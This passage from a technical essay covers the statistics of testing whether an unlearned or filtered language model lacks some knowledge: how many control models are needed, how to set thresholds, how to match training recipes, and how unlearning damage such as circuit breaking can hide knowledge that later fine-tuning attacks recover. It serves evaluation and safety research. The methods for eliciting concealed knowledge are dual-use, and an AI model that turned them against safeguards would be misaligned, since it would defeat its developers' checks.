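The real false-positive rate is the probability that a Student's *t* variable with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom exceeds 1.645/√(1 + 1/*n*). The table gives this rate and the number of standard deviations that each of the two correct rules adds to the mean. The tolerance multipliers for three and five controls are from the *Reliability & Life Testing Handbook, Volume 1*.

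| Controls | Real rate of mean + 1.645*s* | Multiplier for a 5% prediction limit | Multiplier for a 95%/95% tolerance bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | 14.5% | 3.37 | 7.66 |
| **5** | 10.4% | 2.34 | 4.20 |
| **10** | 7.6% | 1.92 | 2.91 |
| **20** | 6.2% | 1.77 | 2.40 |

With three controls, the shortcut gives almost three times as many false positives as the tester intended, mainly because *s* is often far too small when it is estimated from a few scores. The three Marin models that Yamaguchi and colleagues trained have a mean of 54.3 and an estimated standard deviation of 0.25 points. If they were the controls in an absence test, the threshold would be 54.7 with the shortcut, 55.1 with the prediction limit and 56.2 with the tolerance bound. A model that scored 55 would exceed only the first.

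### Judging a threshold on the controls that set it

Counting how many controls exceed a threshold is a poor way to check it when the same controls were used to set it. In the ten-control example, none exceeds mean + 1.645*s*, which is 30.1, so the threshold appears to produce no false positives. But a threshold equal to the highest control would pass this check whatever the scores were, even though the next never-exposed model has a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding it.

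Checking the threshold against the controls used to set it gives too favorable a result, because a high-scoring control raises the mean and standard deviation, and therefore the threshold. If scores follow a bell curve and there are ten controls, on average 4.0% of them will exceed their own mean + 1.645*s*, compared with 7.6% of new models. With five controls, the figures are 1.4% and 10.4%, so using fewer controls makes the check look better even though the threshold works less well on new models. The unlearning benchmark OpenUnlearning picks the threshold that gives the highest accuracy on a fixed collection of models, which also makes the error rates on that collection lower than they will be on new models.

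A fairer check leaves out one control at a time, computes the threshold from the rest, and tests the control that was left out. If the threshold is the highest of the other nine scores, only the control that scored 30 exceeds it. That is one false positive in ten, the average rate expected from a threshold set this way with nine controls. The same control also narrowly exceeds the 5% prediction limit, which is 29.96 when computed from the other nine. One false positive in ten is consistent with a 5% rate, but ten trials are far too few to confirm it.

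The controls can influence the choice of test before anyone computes a threshold. Suppose a tester trains a probe on each of 20 layers and reports the layer where the tested model stands out most from the ten controls. This choice treats the tested model differently from the controls, so the models are no longer exchangeable. If the layers gave independent scores, a never-exposed model would beat all ten controls on at least one layer with probability 1 − (10/11)²⁰, or 85%. Real layers give related scores, so the true probability would be lower, but it could still be far above the 1 in 11 expected for a single layer chosen in advance.

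One remedy is to develop the test on separate models. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, follow this principle in attacks that try to identify a model's training data. They train a classifier to distinguish training examples from others, then apply the rank rule using examples the classifier was not trained on.

With only a few controls, a tester may not be able to set any aside, but can instead treat every model identically. Lee and colleagues, for instance, took the best result from ten learning rates when they attacked a model. The rank rule remains valid as long as each control also gets the best result from the same ten rates. If the tester tuned the attack on the tested model and then ran only the winning setting on the controls, the controls' scores would be too low, and so would the threshold.

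## How many control models a false-positive rate requires

The number of controls needed depends on whether the tester wants to limit the false-positive rate on average or with a stated level of confidence. If the threshold is the highest control score, 19 controls give an average false-positive rate of 5%, but the tester needs 59 to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 5%. A tester who assumes that scores are normally distributed needs far fewer controls, but cannot check that assumption with so few scores.

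### From the ranking to the number of controls

With the highest of *n* control scores as the threshold, the rank rule gives an average false-positive rate of 1/(*n* + 1).

The real rate for a particular set of controls exceeds *r* with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the tester needs

(1 − *r*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or *n* ≥ ln 0.05/ln(1 − *r*).

For small rates, this is about 3/*r*.

| False-positive rate | Controls for this rate on average | Controls for 95% confidence, highest score as threshold | Controls for 95% confidence, second-highest score as threshold |
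|---|---|---|---|
| **25%** | 3 | 11 | 18 |
| **10%** | 9 | 29 | 46 |
| **5%** | 19 | 59 | 93 |
| **1%** | 99 | 299 | 473 |

*Sample Size Determination Under Selection Bias* (2026) gives a formula that covers the whole table. If the threshold is the *k*th highest of *n* control scores, the share of never-exposed models above it follows a Beta(*k*, *n* + 1 − *k*) distribution, with mean *k*/(*n* + 1), whatever the shape of the score distribution. Using the second-highest score instead of the highest takes nearly 60% more controls, but it prevents a single outlier from setting the threshold.

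Setting the threshold at the third-highest of 59 control scores gives an average false-positive rate of 3/60, or 5%. Setting it at the highest of the same scores gives 95% confidence that the rate is at most 5%, but the average rate falls to 1.7% and the test misses more models that have the knowledge.

*Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) points out that these thresholds are often higher than they need to be because ranks are whole numbers. With 38 controls, a tester who wants an average false-positive rate of at most 5% must use the highest score, which gives 2.6%. With 39, the tester can use the second-highest score, which gives exactly 5%. It therefore makes sense to train 19, 39 or 59 controls rather than a number in between.

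Engineers use the same formula in nuclear safety analysis, where 59 runs of a simulation give a limit with 95% confidence. Pál and Makai (2005), in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, object that repeating the procedure often gives a higher limit. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) illustrates this with 1,000 simulated samples of 59 values, where each new maximum has an even chance of exceeding the previous one. The guarantee still holds because each limit is high enough with 95% probability. But two laboratories with 59 controls each could reach different verdicts on the same model. A developer who trains a second batch of controls and keeps the higher threshold makes it easier for the model to pass, so developers should fix the number of controls in advance.

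Only independently trained controls count toward these numbers. Medical laboratories set similar thresholds by measuring samples that lack the target. *Standardization of molecular monitoring of CML* cites laboratory guidelines that call for 60 measurements per batch of reagent, but from only four samples. *Analytical validation of a homologous recombination deficiency signature (HRDsig)* describes a tumor test whose developers took 60 measurements, 12 from each of five samples. Measuring a few samples or models repeatedly is reasonable if most of the variation comes from the measurement, but not if most of it comes from the training seed.

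### What existing collections can show

A tester who already has a set of controls can solve the same formula for the rate. With 95% confidence, the share of never-exposed models that score above the highest control is at most

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The table applies this to collections of different sizes, as if every model in them were a valid control. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) has the largest collection, with 1,024 image classifiers trained on random halves of CIFAR-10. Each image was therefore left out of the training data for about 512 of them.

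| Collection | Controls | Average rate above the highest score | Upper bound with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Marin models** | 3 | 25% | 63% |
| **PolyPythias, one model size** | 10 | 9.1% | 26% |
| **MultiBERTs** | 25 | 3.8% | 11% |
| **CIFAR-10 classifiers that had not seen a given image** | 512 | 0.2% | 0.6% |

Without its two failed runs, the 410-million-parameter PolyPythias group has eight models, and the bound rises to 31%.

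Blatman, Delage and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination*, applied the formula to 21 measurements of radioactive cesium on waste objects. The highest was 156.67 becquerels per square centimeter, so they could be 95% confident that no more than 13.3% of all the objects exceeded that level. For the second-highest value, 79.67, the bound was 20.7%. But they wanted to know how many objects exceeded 100, and the formula gives bounds only at values that occur in the sample. An absence test that uses the formula can likewise bound its false-positive rate only at thresholds equal to a control model's score.

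### What assuming a bell curve saves

If scores follow a bell curve, a tester can set a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate with ten controls instead of 99. The table shows how many standard deviations to add to the controls' mean. The tolerance bounds all have 95% confidence, and *Reliability & Life Testing Handbook, Volume 1* lists the multipliers of the standard deviation for three and five controls.

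| Controls | Prediction limit, 5% | Tolerance bound, 5% | Prediction limit, 1% | Tolerance bound, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | 3.37 | 7.66 | 8.04 | 10.55 |
| **5** | 2.34 | 4.20 | 4.10 | 5.74 |
| **10** | 1.92 | 2.91 | 2.96 | 3.98 |
| **30** | 1.73 | 2.22 | 2.50 | 3.06 |
| **Unlimited** | 1.64 | 1.64 | 2.33 | 2.33 |

Carlini and colleagues tested whether a model's training data included a particular image, aiming for a false-positive rate of 0.1%. An earlier method that made no assumption about the shape of the distribution could not achieve a rate below 1/*N* with *N* comparison models, so even 256 models were too few. By assuming a bell curve, Carlini and colleagues matched that method's results with 400 times fewer models.

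Each CIFAR-10 model took only six minutes to train, which made it practical to train enough of them to check whether the scores followed a bell curve. The probability *p* that a model gave to the correct label did not, but log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] roughly did. When all the comparison models were ones that had not seen the image, switching to this scale raised the share of training images detected from 1.3% to 4.7%. A tester with ten controls would have trouble telling which scale is right.

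Their results also got worse quickly with fewer than 64 models, because so few models gave a poor estimate of each image's standard deviation. Pooling the variance across images helped. An absence tester could likewise pool variance with earlier tests. If six tests each have five controls of their own and the same true spread, the pooled standard deviation has 24 degrees of freedom instead of 4, and the multiplier for a 5% prediction limit falls from 2.34 to 1.87. But if the spread differs between tests, pooling will make some thresholds too low.

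Assuming that scores follow a bell curve reduces the number of controls needed most when the target false-positive rate is far below 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of controls. At those rates, the scores also provide the least evidence about whether the curve is accurate. For a 1% rate, the threshold should be the score that one never-exposed model in 100 exceeds. Ten controls have less than a 10% chance of including such a model. Their scores usually fit a bell curve about as well as they fit a distribution with many more very high scores.

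Blatman and colleagues tested what happens when the assumption is wrong by drawing 5,000 samples from a moderately right-skewed lognormal distribution and computing a tolerance bound for each. The bound should have been too low in 5% of the samples, but it was too low in 17% with ten values per sample and 25% with thirty. More data made the failure more common because the multiplier fell from 2.91 to 2.22, which removed much of the margin that had compensated for the incorrectly assumed shape.

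A weaker assumption is that the scores have a single peak. Blatman and colleagues use the Camp-Meidell inequality, which then limits the share of scores at least *t* above the mean to

1/(1 + 9*t*²/4σ²),

where σ is the standard deviation. To keep this share below 5%, the threshold must be 2.91 standard deviations above the mean, instead of 1.64 for a bell curve. Even so, when they estimated the mean and standard deviation from ten values, the inequality gave too low a risk in 16% of samples. It also does not apply to control scores with two peaks.

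### Testing many layers and attacks

Suppose a tester runs six attacks and trains probes on ten layers after each one. If the 60 results were independent and each had a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or 95%. The US Environmental Protection Agency warns of the same problem in its guidance on groundwater monitoring, where operators test for many chemicals at many wells. With 100 tests at 1% each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63%.

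The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted rate by the number of tests. Each of the 60 tests then gets a rate of 0.083%, and the rank rule would need 1,199 controls.

Using each model's maximum result takes far fewer:

1. For each combination of layer and attack, express every model's score as a number of standard deviations above the mean of the other models, so that the combinations are comparable.
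2. Take each model's highest value over all 60 combinations.
3. Apply the rank rule to these maxima.

Nineteen controls are again enough for an average false-positive rate of 5%. The procedure treats all 20 models alike, so their maxima are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, no matter how the 60 results depend on one another. *Permutation in genetic association studies with covariates* (2016) applies the same idea to genetic data. It uses shuffled labels in place of control models and adds the same 1 to the count.

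The method is named after Westfall and Young. Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann (2011), in *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall-Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence*, explain why it finds more real effects than Bonferroni when tests are correlated. If all ten layers always gave the same result after an attack, the tester would effectively have six tests, and each could use a rate of 0.85% instead of 0.083%. The distribution of the maximum accounts for such correlation automatically.

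Meinshausen and colleagues also proved that, as the number of tests grows, no other method with a single threshold does better, provided that the tests depend on each other only within small groups and that few of them have real effects. Absence tests may not meet the second condition, because knowledge that a probe can read from one layer can often be read from neighboring layers too. An average over layers could then detect it more reliably than the maximum. The tester can use either, but has to choose before seeing the tested model's results.

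Searching many combinations also raises the threshold for flagging a model. If the results are independent and follow bell curves, a model must score 3.14 standard deviations above the mean on at least one combination, compared with 1.64 when there is only one. For groundwater, the EPA suggests limiting the formal tests to perhaps 10 to 15 chemicals that reliably indicate a leak. A tester could likewise use separate development models to choose a few promising layers and attacks.

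Setting a separate threshold for each combination requires more controls. Pál and Makai point out that the formula behind the number 59 changes when two or more outputs each have their own limit. If two scores each have a threshold set at the highest control value, up to 93 controls are needed for 95% confidence that no more than 5% of never-exposed models exceed either threshold. With a single threshold on the maximum, 59 are still enough.

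Another approach is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of positive results that are false. Zhao and colleagues do this in their search for training examples. The usual method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, sorts the *m* *p*-values from lowest to highest and finds the largest *i* for which the *i*th value is at most *i*α/*m*. It then declares the results with the *i* lowest *p*-values positive. Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure controls the false discovery rate on average even when all the tested items share one set of controls.

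This suits a developer who screens many models and will investigate each one the test flags. It is less useful for reaching one verdict from 60 combinations. With 19 controls, no *p*-value can be below 5%, so the procedure would flag nothing unless the model beat every control on all 60 combinations. With 99 controls, the model would have to beat every control on 12 of them, or nearly every control on a larger number.

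A test can also have a low false discovery rate and still wrongly flag a large share of never-exposed models. Suppose a developer screens 100 models, of which only ten are never-exposed, and the test flags 60. With a false discovery rate of 5%, three of the flagged models could be never-exposed, which is a false-positive rate of 30%.

### The smallest detectable amount of knowledge

The power of a test is the probability that it flags a model that has the knowledge. Suppose that scores for exposed models, which trained on the knowledge, and never-exposed models follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, but exposed models have a higher mean. With unlimited controls, the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate is 1.64 standard deviations above the never-exposed mean. For 80% power, the exposed mean must be 0.84 standard deviations above that threshold. The smallest difference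 in means that the test can detect with 80% power is therefore about 2.5 standard deviations.

With fewer controls, the shift has to be larger. Rittmo and McIntosh, in *The R package singcar*, give the formula for comparing one patient with a small healthy group. Applied to a prediction limit and a shift of δ standard deviations, it is

power = P(*T* > *t*(*n* − 1, 1 − α)),

where *T* follows a noncentral *t* distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom and noncentrality δ/√(1 + 1/*n*). The table gives results for a 5% rate, with shifts in standard deviations. The tolerance bound has 95% confidence.

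| Controls | Shift detected with 80% power, prediction limit | Shift detected with 80% power, tolerance bound | Chance of detecting a shift of 2.5, prediction limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | 4.6 | 9.9 | 42% |
| **5** | 3.3 | 5.5 | 59% |
| **10** | 2.8 | 3.9 | 71% |
| **30** | 2.6 | 3.1 | 78% |
| **Unlimited** | 2.5 | 2.5 | 80% |

Most of the improvement comes with the first ten controls. Rittmo and McIntosh found the same in an example where the patient's expected score was 2 standard deviations from the healthy mean. With sixteen healthy people, the test had 58% power. Each further person added less than half a percentage point, and an unlimited number would raise the power to only 64%.

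The rank rule has almost as much power as the prediction limit once there are enough controls to use it. With 19 controls whose scores follow a bell curve, it detects a shift of 2.8 standard deviations with 80% power, compared with 2.7 for the prediction limit. A tester with 19 controls therefore has little reason to assume a bell curve for a 5% test. With 59 controls, using the third-highest score as the threshold detects a shift of 2.6. Using the highest score gives 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is at most 5%, but raises the detectable shift to 3.2.

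In its guidance, the EPA bases its benchmark for acceptable power on a reference case with ten uncontaminated samples and a 1% prediction limit. It recommends at least 55% to 60% power to detect an increase of 3 standard deviations, and 80% to 85% for an increase of 4. An absence test with ten controls and a 1% false-positive rate would meet this benchmark if the scores were normally distributed, but would miss nearly one in five models whose scores shifted by 4 standard deviations.

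How much knowledge these shifts represent depends on the test. In an invented example, never-exposed models score 34% on average on multiple-choice questions, with a standard deviation of 2 points. An exposed model knows a share *w* of the answers and does as well as a never-exposed model on the rest, so its expected score is 34 + 66*w*. With ten controls, the detectable shift is 5.7 points, so the smallest detectable *w* is 5.7/66, or 8.6% of the answers. Five controls raise this to 10%, while an unlimited number lower it only to 7.5%.

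Halving the standard deviation to 1 point would lower the detectable share to 4.3% with the same ten controls. Reducing the spread can therefore help more than training any number of additional controls. Asking more questions or repeating the attacks will reduce the spread if it is mostly measurement noise. Otherwise, the tester needs an attack that produces a larger shift.

### Adding models that have the knowledge

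A developer has to train exposed models by the same recipe, with the knowledge left in the data, to measure the shift instead of assuming it. These positive controls also show whether the test is too weak to detect that knowledge.

Exposed models contribute less to the threshold. Carlini and colleagues compared an attack that used models trained with and without a given image to one that used only models trained without it. With the same total number of models and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, leaving out the exposed models reduced the detection rate for training images by at most 20%. A developer with a small budget should therefore first train enough never-exposed controls for the chosen false-positive rate.

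If the threshold is already fixed and the test flags all *m* new exposed models, the developer can be 95% confident that its power is at least 0.05^(1/*m*). This lower bound is only 37% for three models and 74% for ten, and it reaches 80% only with 14 or more.

Positive controls should include models with only a little of the knowledge, since a test that detects the full amount may miss a trace. *eDNA-based monitoring of Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis and Batrachochytrium salamandrivorans with ddPCR* shows how biologists use weak positive samples, in a search for two fungi in Luxembourg ponds. For the first fungus, the researchers set a threshold 3 standard deviations above the mean of 190 samples without any target DNA. They then added 3 standard deviations of the weakest detectable positive sample to get the limit of detection. For a language model, the weak positive controls could be models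 trained on a tenth or a hundredth of the withheld documents.

Suppose a model scores below the threshold, and the test flagged ten out of ten control models trained on a tenth of the documents. The developer can then say with 95% confidence that the test would flag at least 74% of models trained that way. The model may still have a smaller amount of knowledge, or knowledge that only a stronger attack would reveal.

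The negative result also lowers the odds that the model was exposed. With a false-positive rate of 5% and a power of 80%, it divides them by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. If exposure seemed 50% likely before the test, its probability falls to 17%. With three controls and a shift of 2.5 standard deviations, the power is 42%, and a negative result lowers the probability only to 38%.

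## Whether the controls match the model under test

A threshold based on a thousand controls can still be wrong if the controls were trained with a different recipe than the model under test. More controls give a more precise estimate of their own population, but the model under test may not belong to that population.

Suppose never-exposed models trained with the tested model's recipe average 36%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The tester's ten controls come from a slightly different recipe that averages 34%, with the same standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, a prediction limit meant to give a 5% false-positive rate actually gives 22%. The table also shows the opposite error, and how often the test detects a model whose score is 5 points higher because of exposure.

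| Average of the controls' recipe | False-positive rate, ten controls | False-positive rate, unlimited controls | Exposed models detected, ten controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 points too low** | 22% | 26% | 92% |
| **Correct** | 5% | 5% | 71% |
| **2 points too high** | 0.6% | 0.4% | 37% |

When the controls score too low, adding more of them slightly raises the false-positive rate, because it removes the extra margin that a small sample requires. The rank rule also fails, because models from different recipes are not exchangeable. With the highest of 19 control scores as the threshold, the same two-point gap raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 23%.

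### What has to match

The controls should share the following with the model under test:

- the architecture and number of parameters
- the number of training tokens
- the training data, apart from the knowledge in question
- any post-training (training that follows pretraining, such as practice in following instructions)
- the attack, including its budget of steps and data

Differences in training recipe can change a model's score as much as removing the knowledge does. The unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model that O'Brien and colleagues trained scored 43% on their 868 biology questions. Six other open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters scored between 52% and 65%, probably because their developers used far more training data and tuned the settings more carefully. Even the smallest gap, about 9 points, is as large as the effect of filtering biology out of the training data.

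Post-training shifts scores less, but still enough to matter. If only the tested model received the multiple-choice practice that raised a filtered model's score by 2 points, that alone would produce the error in the first row of the table. Instruction training can move scores either way. On these questions, the instruction-trained version of OLMo 2 7B scored 1.8 points lower than the original, while Gemma 3 4B's scored 1.3 points higher.

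Attack budgets vary even more. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biology papers. In the ten earlier studies they list, the longest attacks ranged from 8 to 3,000 steps. A long attack can teach a model the subject, as it taught the oracle multiplication, so a model attacked for 10,000 steps may look knowledgeable compared with controls attacked for 500.

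### What a filter removes and what it misses

The training data are the hardest condition to match, because someone has to decide which documents contain the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues made that decision in several ways. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific papers and instruction examples. They left the data unfiltered for one model and applied one or both of two filters for the others.

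The first filter flags any document that contains at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from 15,231 papers on the biology to be removed. The second filter is a classifier, trained on about 198,000 labeled documents, that clears the flagged documents it classifies as harmless.

The strong filter removes every document the word list flags, which is 8.4% of the documents in the first stage of training and 9.4% in the second. The weak filter does the same in the first stage, but in the second it removes only the flagged documents that the classifier also rejects, about 5% of the total. The filtered models were trained on some of the remaining text more than once to keep the number of training tokens equal.

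Most of the web pages that the word list removes seem harmless. A language model reviewed about 75,000 flagged web documents and found the relevant biology in only about 11% of them. The classifier makes mistakes too, such as rejecting a news story about oil prices during the pandemic and an encyclopedia article on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short.

It is harder to know what the filters let through. On a labeled test set, the word list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but most of these were papers like the ones that supplied the terms, or rewritten versions of such papers. The web documents in the test set had all been flagged by the list already, so they could not show how many relevant web pages the list missed. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure the filters' accuracy on the training data itself because labeling enough documents would have been too difficult.

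"Never-exposed" therefore means something different at each filter strength. The strong filter also removes a good deal of ordinary virology, immunology and news about epidemics. Weaker filters leave in more of this material, and perhaps more of the target biology. The researchers also released an extra-weak version, which uses a much higher confidence threshold for rejecting documents and removes only 0.9% of them in the first stage and 2.0% in the second.

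The right filter for the controls depends on the model under test. If a developer trained that model on strongly filtered data, the controls need the strong filter too. More weakly filtered controls might score too high, and the test could then miss forbidden text that had leaked into the tested model's data. If the model instead trained on everything and then went through unlearning, its training data included the harmless documents that the strong filter removes by mistake. Strongly filtered controls would lack the neighboring knowledge in those documents and could set the threshold too low. A more precise filter gives a better match, as long as it doesn't let through too much of the target biology.

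Even perfectly matched controls can't show whether the filter missed relevant text. Any text it misses reaches both the controls and the tested model, so it raises the threshold along with the score. A score below the threshold then shows only that the model seems to know no more than others trained on the same filtered data. To check the filter, a developer would have to compare the controls with models trained on more strictly filtered data.

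### One model for each filter

O'Brien and colleagues tried four combinations of the filters in the two stages of training. The table gives percentage scores for multiple choice and for the format in which the model rates each answer separately.

| First stage | Second stage | Multiple choice | Rating answers separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No filter** | No filter | 43.0 | 36.3 |
| **Word list (strong)** | Word list | 35.4 | 24.4 |
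| **Word list (weak)** | Word list and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 |
| **Word list and classifier** | Word list and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 |
| **Word list and classifier** | Word list | 36.8 | 25.2 |

The filtered models' scores differ by up to 2.8 points on multiple choice, but the differences don't clearly follow filter strength. The model with the lowest multiple-choice score has the highest score of the four when it rates answers separately. The filters, the training seeds or the choice of questions may cause these differences.

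These causes cannot be separated because O'Brien and colleagues report only one model for each combination, with no run repeated from a new training seed. The one random seed in their published settings, 42, is for the classifier. Their error bars come from repeating each attack three or four times on the same model, so they do not include variation between training runs.

This hardly matters for an effect as large as the one reported. If filter strength made no difference, the four filtered models would be four controls from one recipe, with a mean of 35.3 and a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The 5% prediction limit would be 38.3, and the unfiltered model scored 43.0, well above it. But if a model had seen only a little of the biology and scored 38, the result of the test would depend on how much of the 1.1 points came from seeds and how much from filters.

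### A pool of deliberately varied models

Researchers who compare many kinds of unlearned models can't train matched controls for each one, so they sometimes vary the controls on purpose. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) built a varied pool of controls to find out which measures of knowledge are reliable. It used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. A model can learn about these authors only from this material.

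The target knowledge was one tenth of the set, or 400 questions and answers. All the models started from the same pretrained Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and the researchers fine-tuned them on the other nine tenths plus one of these additions:

| Models with the target facts | Models without the target facts |
|---|---|
| The original questions and answers | Nothing |
| Paraphrased answers | The same questions with wrong answers |
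| Biographies of the invented authors | Biographies of real celebrities |

For each of the three additions, they used five learning rates and saved the model after 5 and 10 passes through the data, which gave 30 models with the facts and 30 without. The models trained on wrong answers are particularly useful controls because they were trained on the questions but lack the facts. A measure that picks up familiarity with the questions instead of knowledge of the facts will score them too high.

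Dorna and colleagues tested 12 measures on 30 models with the facts and 30 without. They judged each measure by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen model from the first group scores higher than a randomly chosen model from the second. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUCs ranged from 0.71, for the probability of a paraphrased answer, to 0.95, for the Truth Ratio, which compares the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect answer.

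For each measure, the researchers chose the threshold that classified the most models correctly. This treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad and doesn't hold either error rate to a chosen level.

All 60 models in the pool start from the same pretrained weights, so they differ in recipe but not in pretraining seed. Dorna and colleagues describe no repeats with different fine-tuning seeds. The 30 models without the facts come from only 15 runs, with two closely related checkpoints per run. A tester therefore can't use the formulas for independent controls to calculate a false-positive rate from these 30 scores.

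A varied pool still has advantages. An outside tester may not know how a developer trained the model, and a measure that works across many training recipes is less likely to depend on a quirk of one recipe. But the designers chose the recipes, so the share of the pool above a threshold doesn't estimate any particular probability. Adding more runs at high learning rates, for instance, might change that share.

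Controls from varied recipes and controls from a single recipe can both give the wrong threshold. Suppose the average scores of different recipes have a standard deviation of 3 points, and scores from different seeds within a recipe have a standard deviation of 2 points. A varied pool then has a standard deviation of √(3² + 2²), or 3.6 points, and a 5% threshold lies 5.9 points above its mean. With many controls from a single recipe, the threshold would be only 3.3 points above that recipe's mean.

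If the tested model comes from an average recipe and exposure has raised its score by 5 points, a test using matched controls detects the exposure 80% of the time, compared with 32% for the varied pool. But if the tested model was never exposed and comes from a recipe that scores 4 points above average, a test using controls from the average recipe wrongly flags it 64% of the time, compared with 17% for the varied pool.

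A tester who knows the training recipe of the model under test should set the threshold with new seeds of that recipe. A pool of control models trained with different recipes is better for choosing a measure beforehand, which is how Dorna and colleagues mainly used theirs. If the recipe is unknown, a varied pool may be the only option, but it should include several seeds of each recipe so that the tester can see the spread from both seeds and recipes.

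The choice of measure may not carry over to other kinds of model. *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) similarly compared 13 measures on models that handle images as well as text. A statistical comparison with a reference model never exposed to the knowledge best separated models that had it from models that didn't, but this measure did less well after the model under test was trained further or its weights were compressed.

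### Activation patching on the same pools

In May 2026, a measure based on activation patching, which replaces some of one model's activations with another's, separated pools of the same design slightly better. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, compare the model under test with two others. The full model has learned all the facts, and the retain model has learned everything except the target facts. For each target fact, the method works as follows:

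1. Give the full model the question and the correct answer, and record the log-probability it assigns to the key words of the answer.
2. In one layer, at the positions where the model predicts those words, replace its activations with the retain model's. Call the average drop in log-probability *a*.
3. Repeat step 2 for every layer, and keep the layers where *a* is above 0.05.
4. In each of these layers, use the tested model's activations instead, and call the drop *b*.
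5. Calculate *b*/*a* for each layer, counting negative values as 0 and values above 1 as 1. Average the ratios, giving more weight to layers with a larger *a*.

The model's score is the average over all the facts. A score near 0 means that the full model can still read the facts from the tested model's activations, and a score of 1 means that it can read them no better than it can from the retain model's activations. In one layer of a published example, *a* was 1.299 and *b* was 0.299. The ratio *b*/*a* was 0.23, so most of the knowledge was still there.

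The measure had an AUC of 0.971, the highest of the 20 that Lee, Kim and Jo tested, followed by Truth Ratio with 0.947. A cut-off of 0.77 on the new measure best separated the two pools. If the models were independent draws, an AUC of 0.971 from two groups of 30 would have a standard error of about 0.02, so the lead over Truth Ratio may be due to chance. Some older measures also had noticeably different results from those Dorna and colleagues reported. The AUC for exact memorization, the share of answer tokens that a model predicts correctly, fell from 0.90 to 0.82.

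Scores from partly exposed models show how much a model can know and still meet the cut-off. A 1-billion-parameter model that had seen 90% of the target facts scored 0.15, and one that had seen half of them scored 0.50. If scores keep following the share of unseen facts, a model that had seen a fifth of the facts would score about 0.8 and pass the knowledge-absence test.

Every score depends on a single retain model, which is the method's main weakness as an absence test. That model scores exactly 1 because the method compares it with itself. A retain model trained from another seed would give different values of *a*, and so different scores for every tested model. A tester could repeat the test with several retain models and see how much the verdict changes. Ranking 150 unlearned models by their drops alone, without a retain model, gives almost the same order, but the drops provide no reference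 value for judging a single model.

The method also relies on all the models having a common origin, because models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights still organize their activations in similar ways. Models pretrained from different seeds generally don't, so patching activations between them would probably disrupt the full model's predictions regardless of what the tested model knew. The measure may therefore be unusable with controls pretrained from new seeds, which are the controls an absence test most needs.

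### Damage from unlearning

An unlearned model can differ from every never-exposed control because the unlearning procedure damaged it. Dorna and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods using a combined forgetting score, where a higher score means the model shows less knowledge. Their never-exposed model scored 0.31 because it could still predict parts of the answers from general knowledge and style. GradDiff, which trains a model to make the target text less likely, produced a model that scored 0.97, meaning it did far worse on the target text than the model that had never seen it.

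They also measured how closely each model resembled the never-exposed one under membership inference, a way of estimating from a model's outputs whether a text was in its training data. On a scale where the never-exposed model scores 1, the GradDiff model scored 0.003. It is easy to tell apart from a control, but the difference reflects excessive unlearning and is not evidence of remaining knowledge.

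Differences in activations can be just as misleading. When Lee, Kim and Jo also scored the pools by how closely each model's activations resembled the retain model's, the AUC was only 0.65. A model can process text differently from a control without having the knowledge, or resemble the control and still have it.

Their patching measure counts any ratio above 1 as 1, so a model gets a perfect score for forgetting even if its activations are scrambled enough to ruin the full model's predictions. Lee, Kim and Jo recommend checking general ability alongside the score. When they and Dorna and colleagues tested how stable their measures were, they left out unlearned models that had lost more than 20% of their general ability.

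Damage can also hide knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues treated their unfiltered model with circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its own activations when it processes text on the forbidden biology. On multiple-choice questions, the treated model scored lower than the filtered models, although it had trained on the biology and they had not. When the researchers then fine-tuned the models on unrelated Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores didn't improve. The fine-tuning text did not supply the biology, so the treated model must have kept it in its weights.

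Another of their experiments suggests a simple check for damage. They wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well, because an undamaged model can find the answer in the abstract even if it lacks the knowledge. Filtered models that had also gone through circuit breaking did badly. If an unlearned model fails such an open-book test, its low score without the abstract is weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

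A more thorough solution is to apply the same unlearning procedure to the never-exposed controls, so that they have similar damage. O'Brien and colleagues made controls of this kind by adding circuit breaking to filtered models, although their purpose was to see whether the two defenses work well together. These models resisted fine-tuning on biology papers at least as well as models with filtering alone, while the unfiltered model with circuit breaking recovered much sooner, so damage alone doesn't explain its recovery.

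However, most unlearning methods need the documents that the model is supposed to forget, so applying one to a control exposes the control to those documents. Even false information about a subject can affect the score. When O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on biology papers rewritten to be wrong, the models' scores on the real questions often rose, perhaps because the models became better at exploiting cues in the questions. Testers could avoid this exposure by having the controls unlearn a different subject, but the unlearning might then damage the controls differently.

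## Substitutes for full retraining

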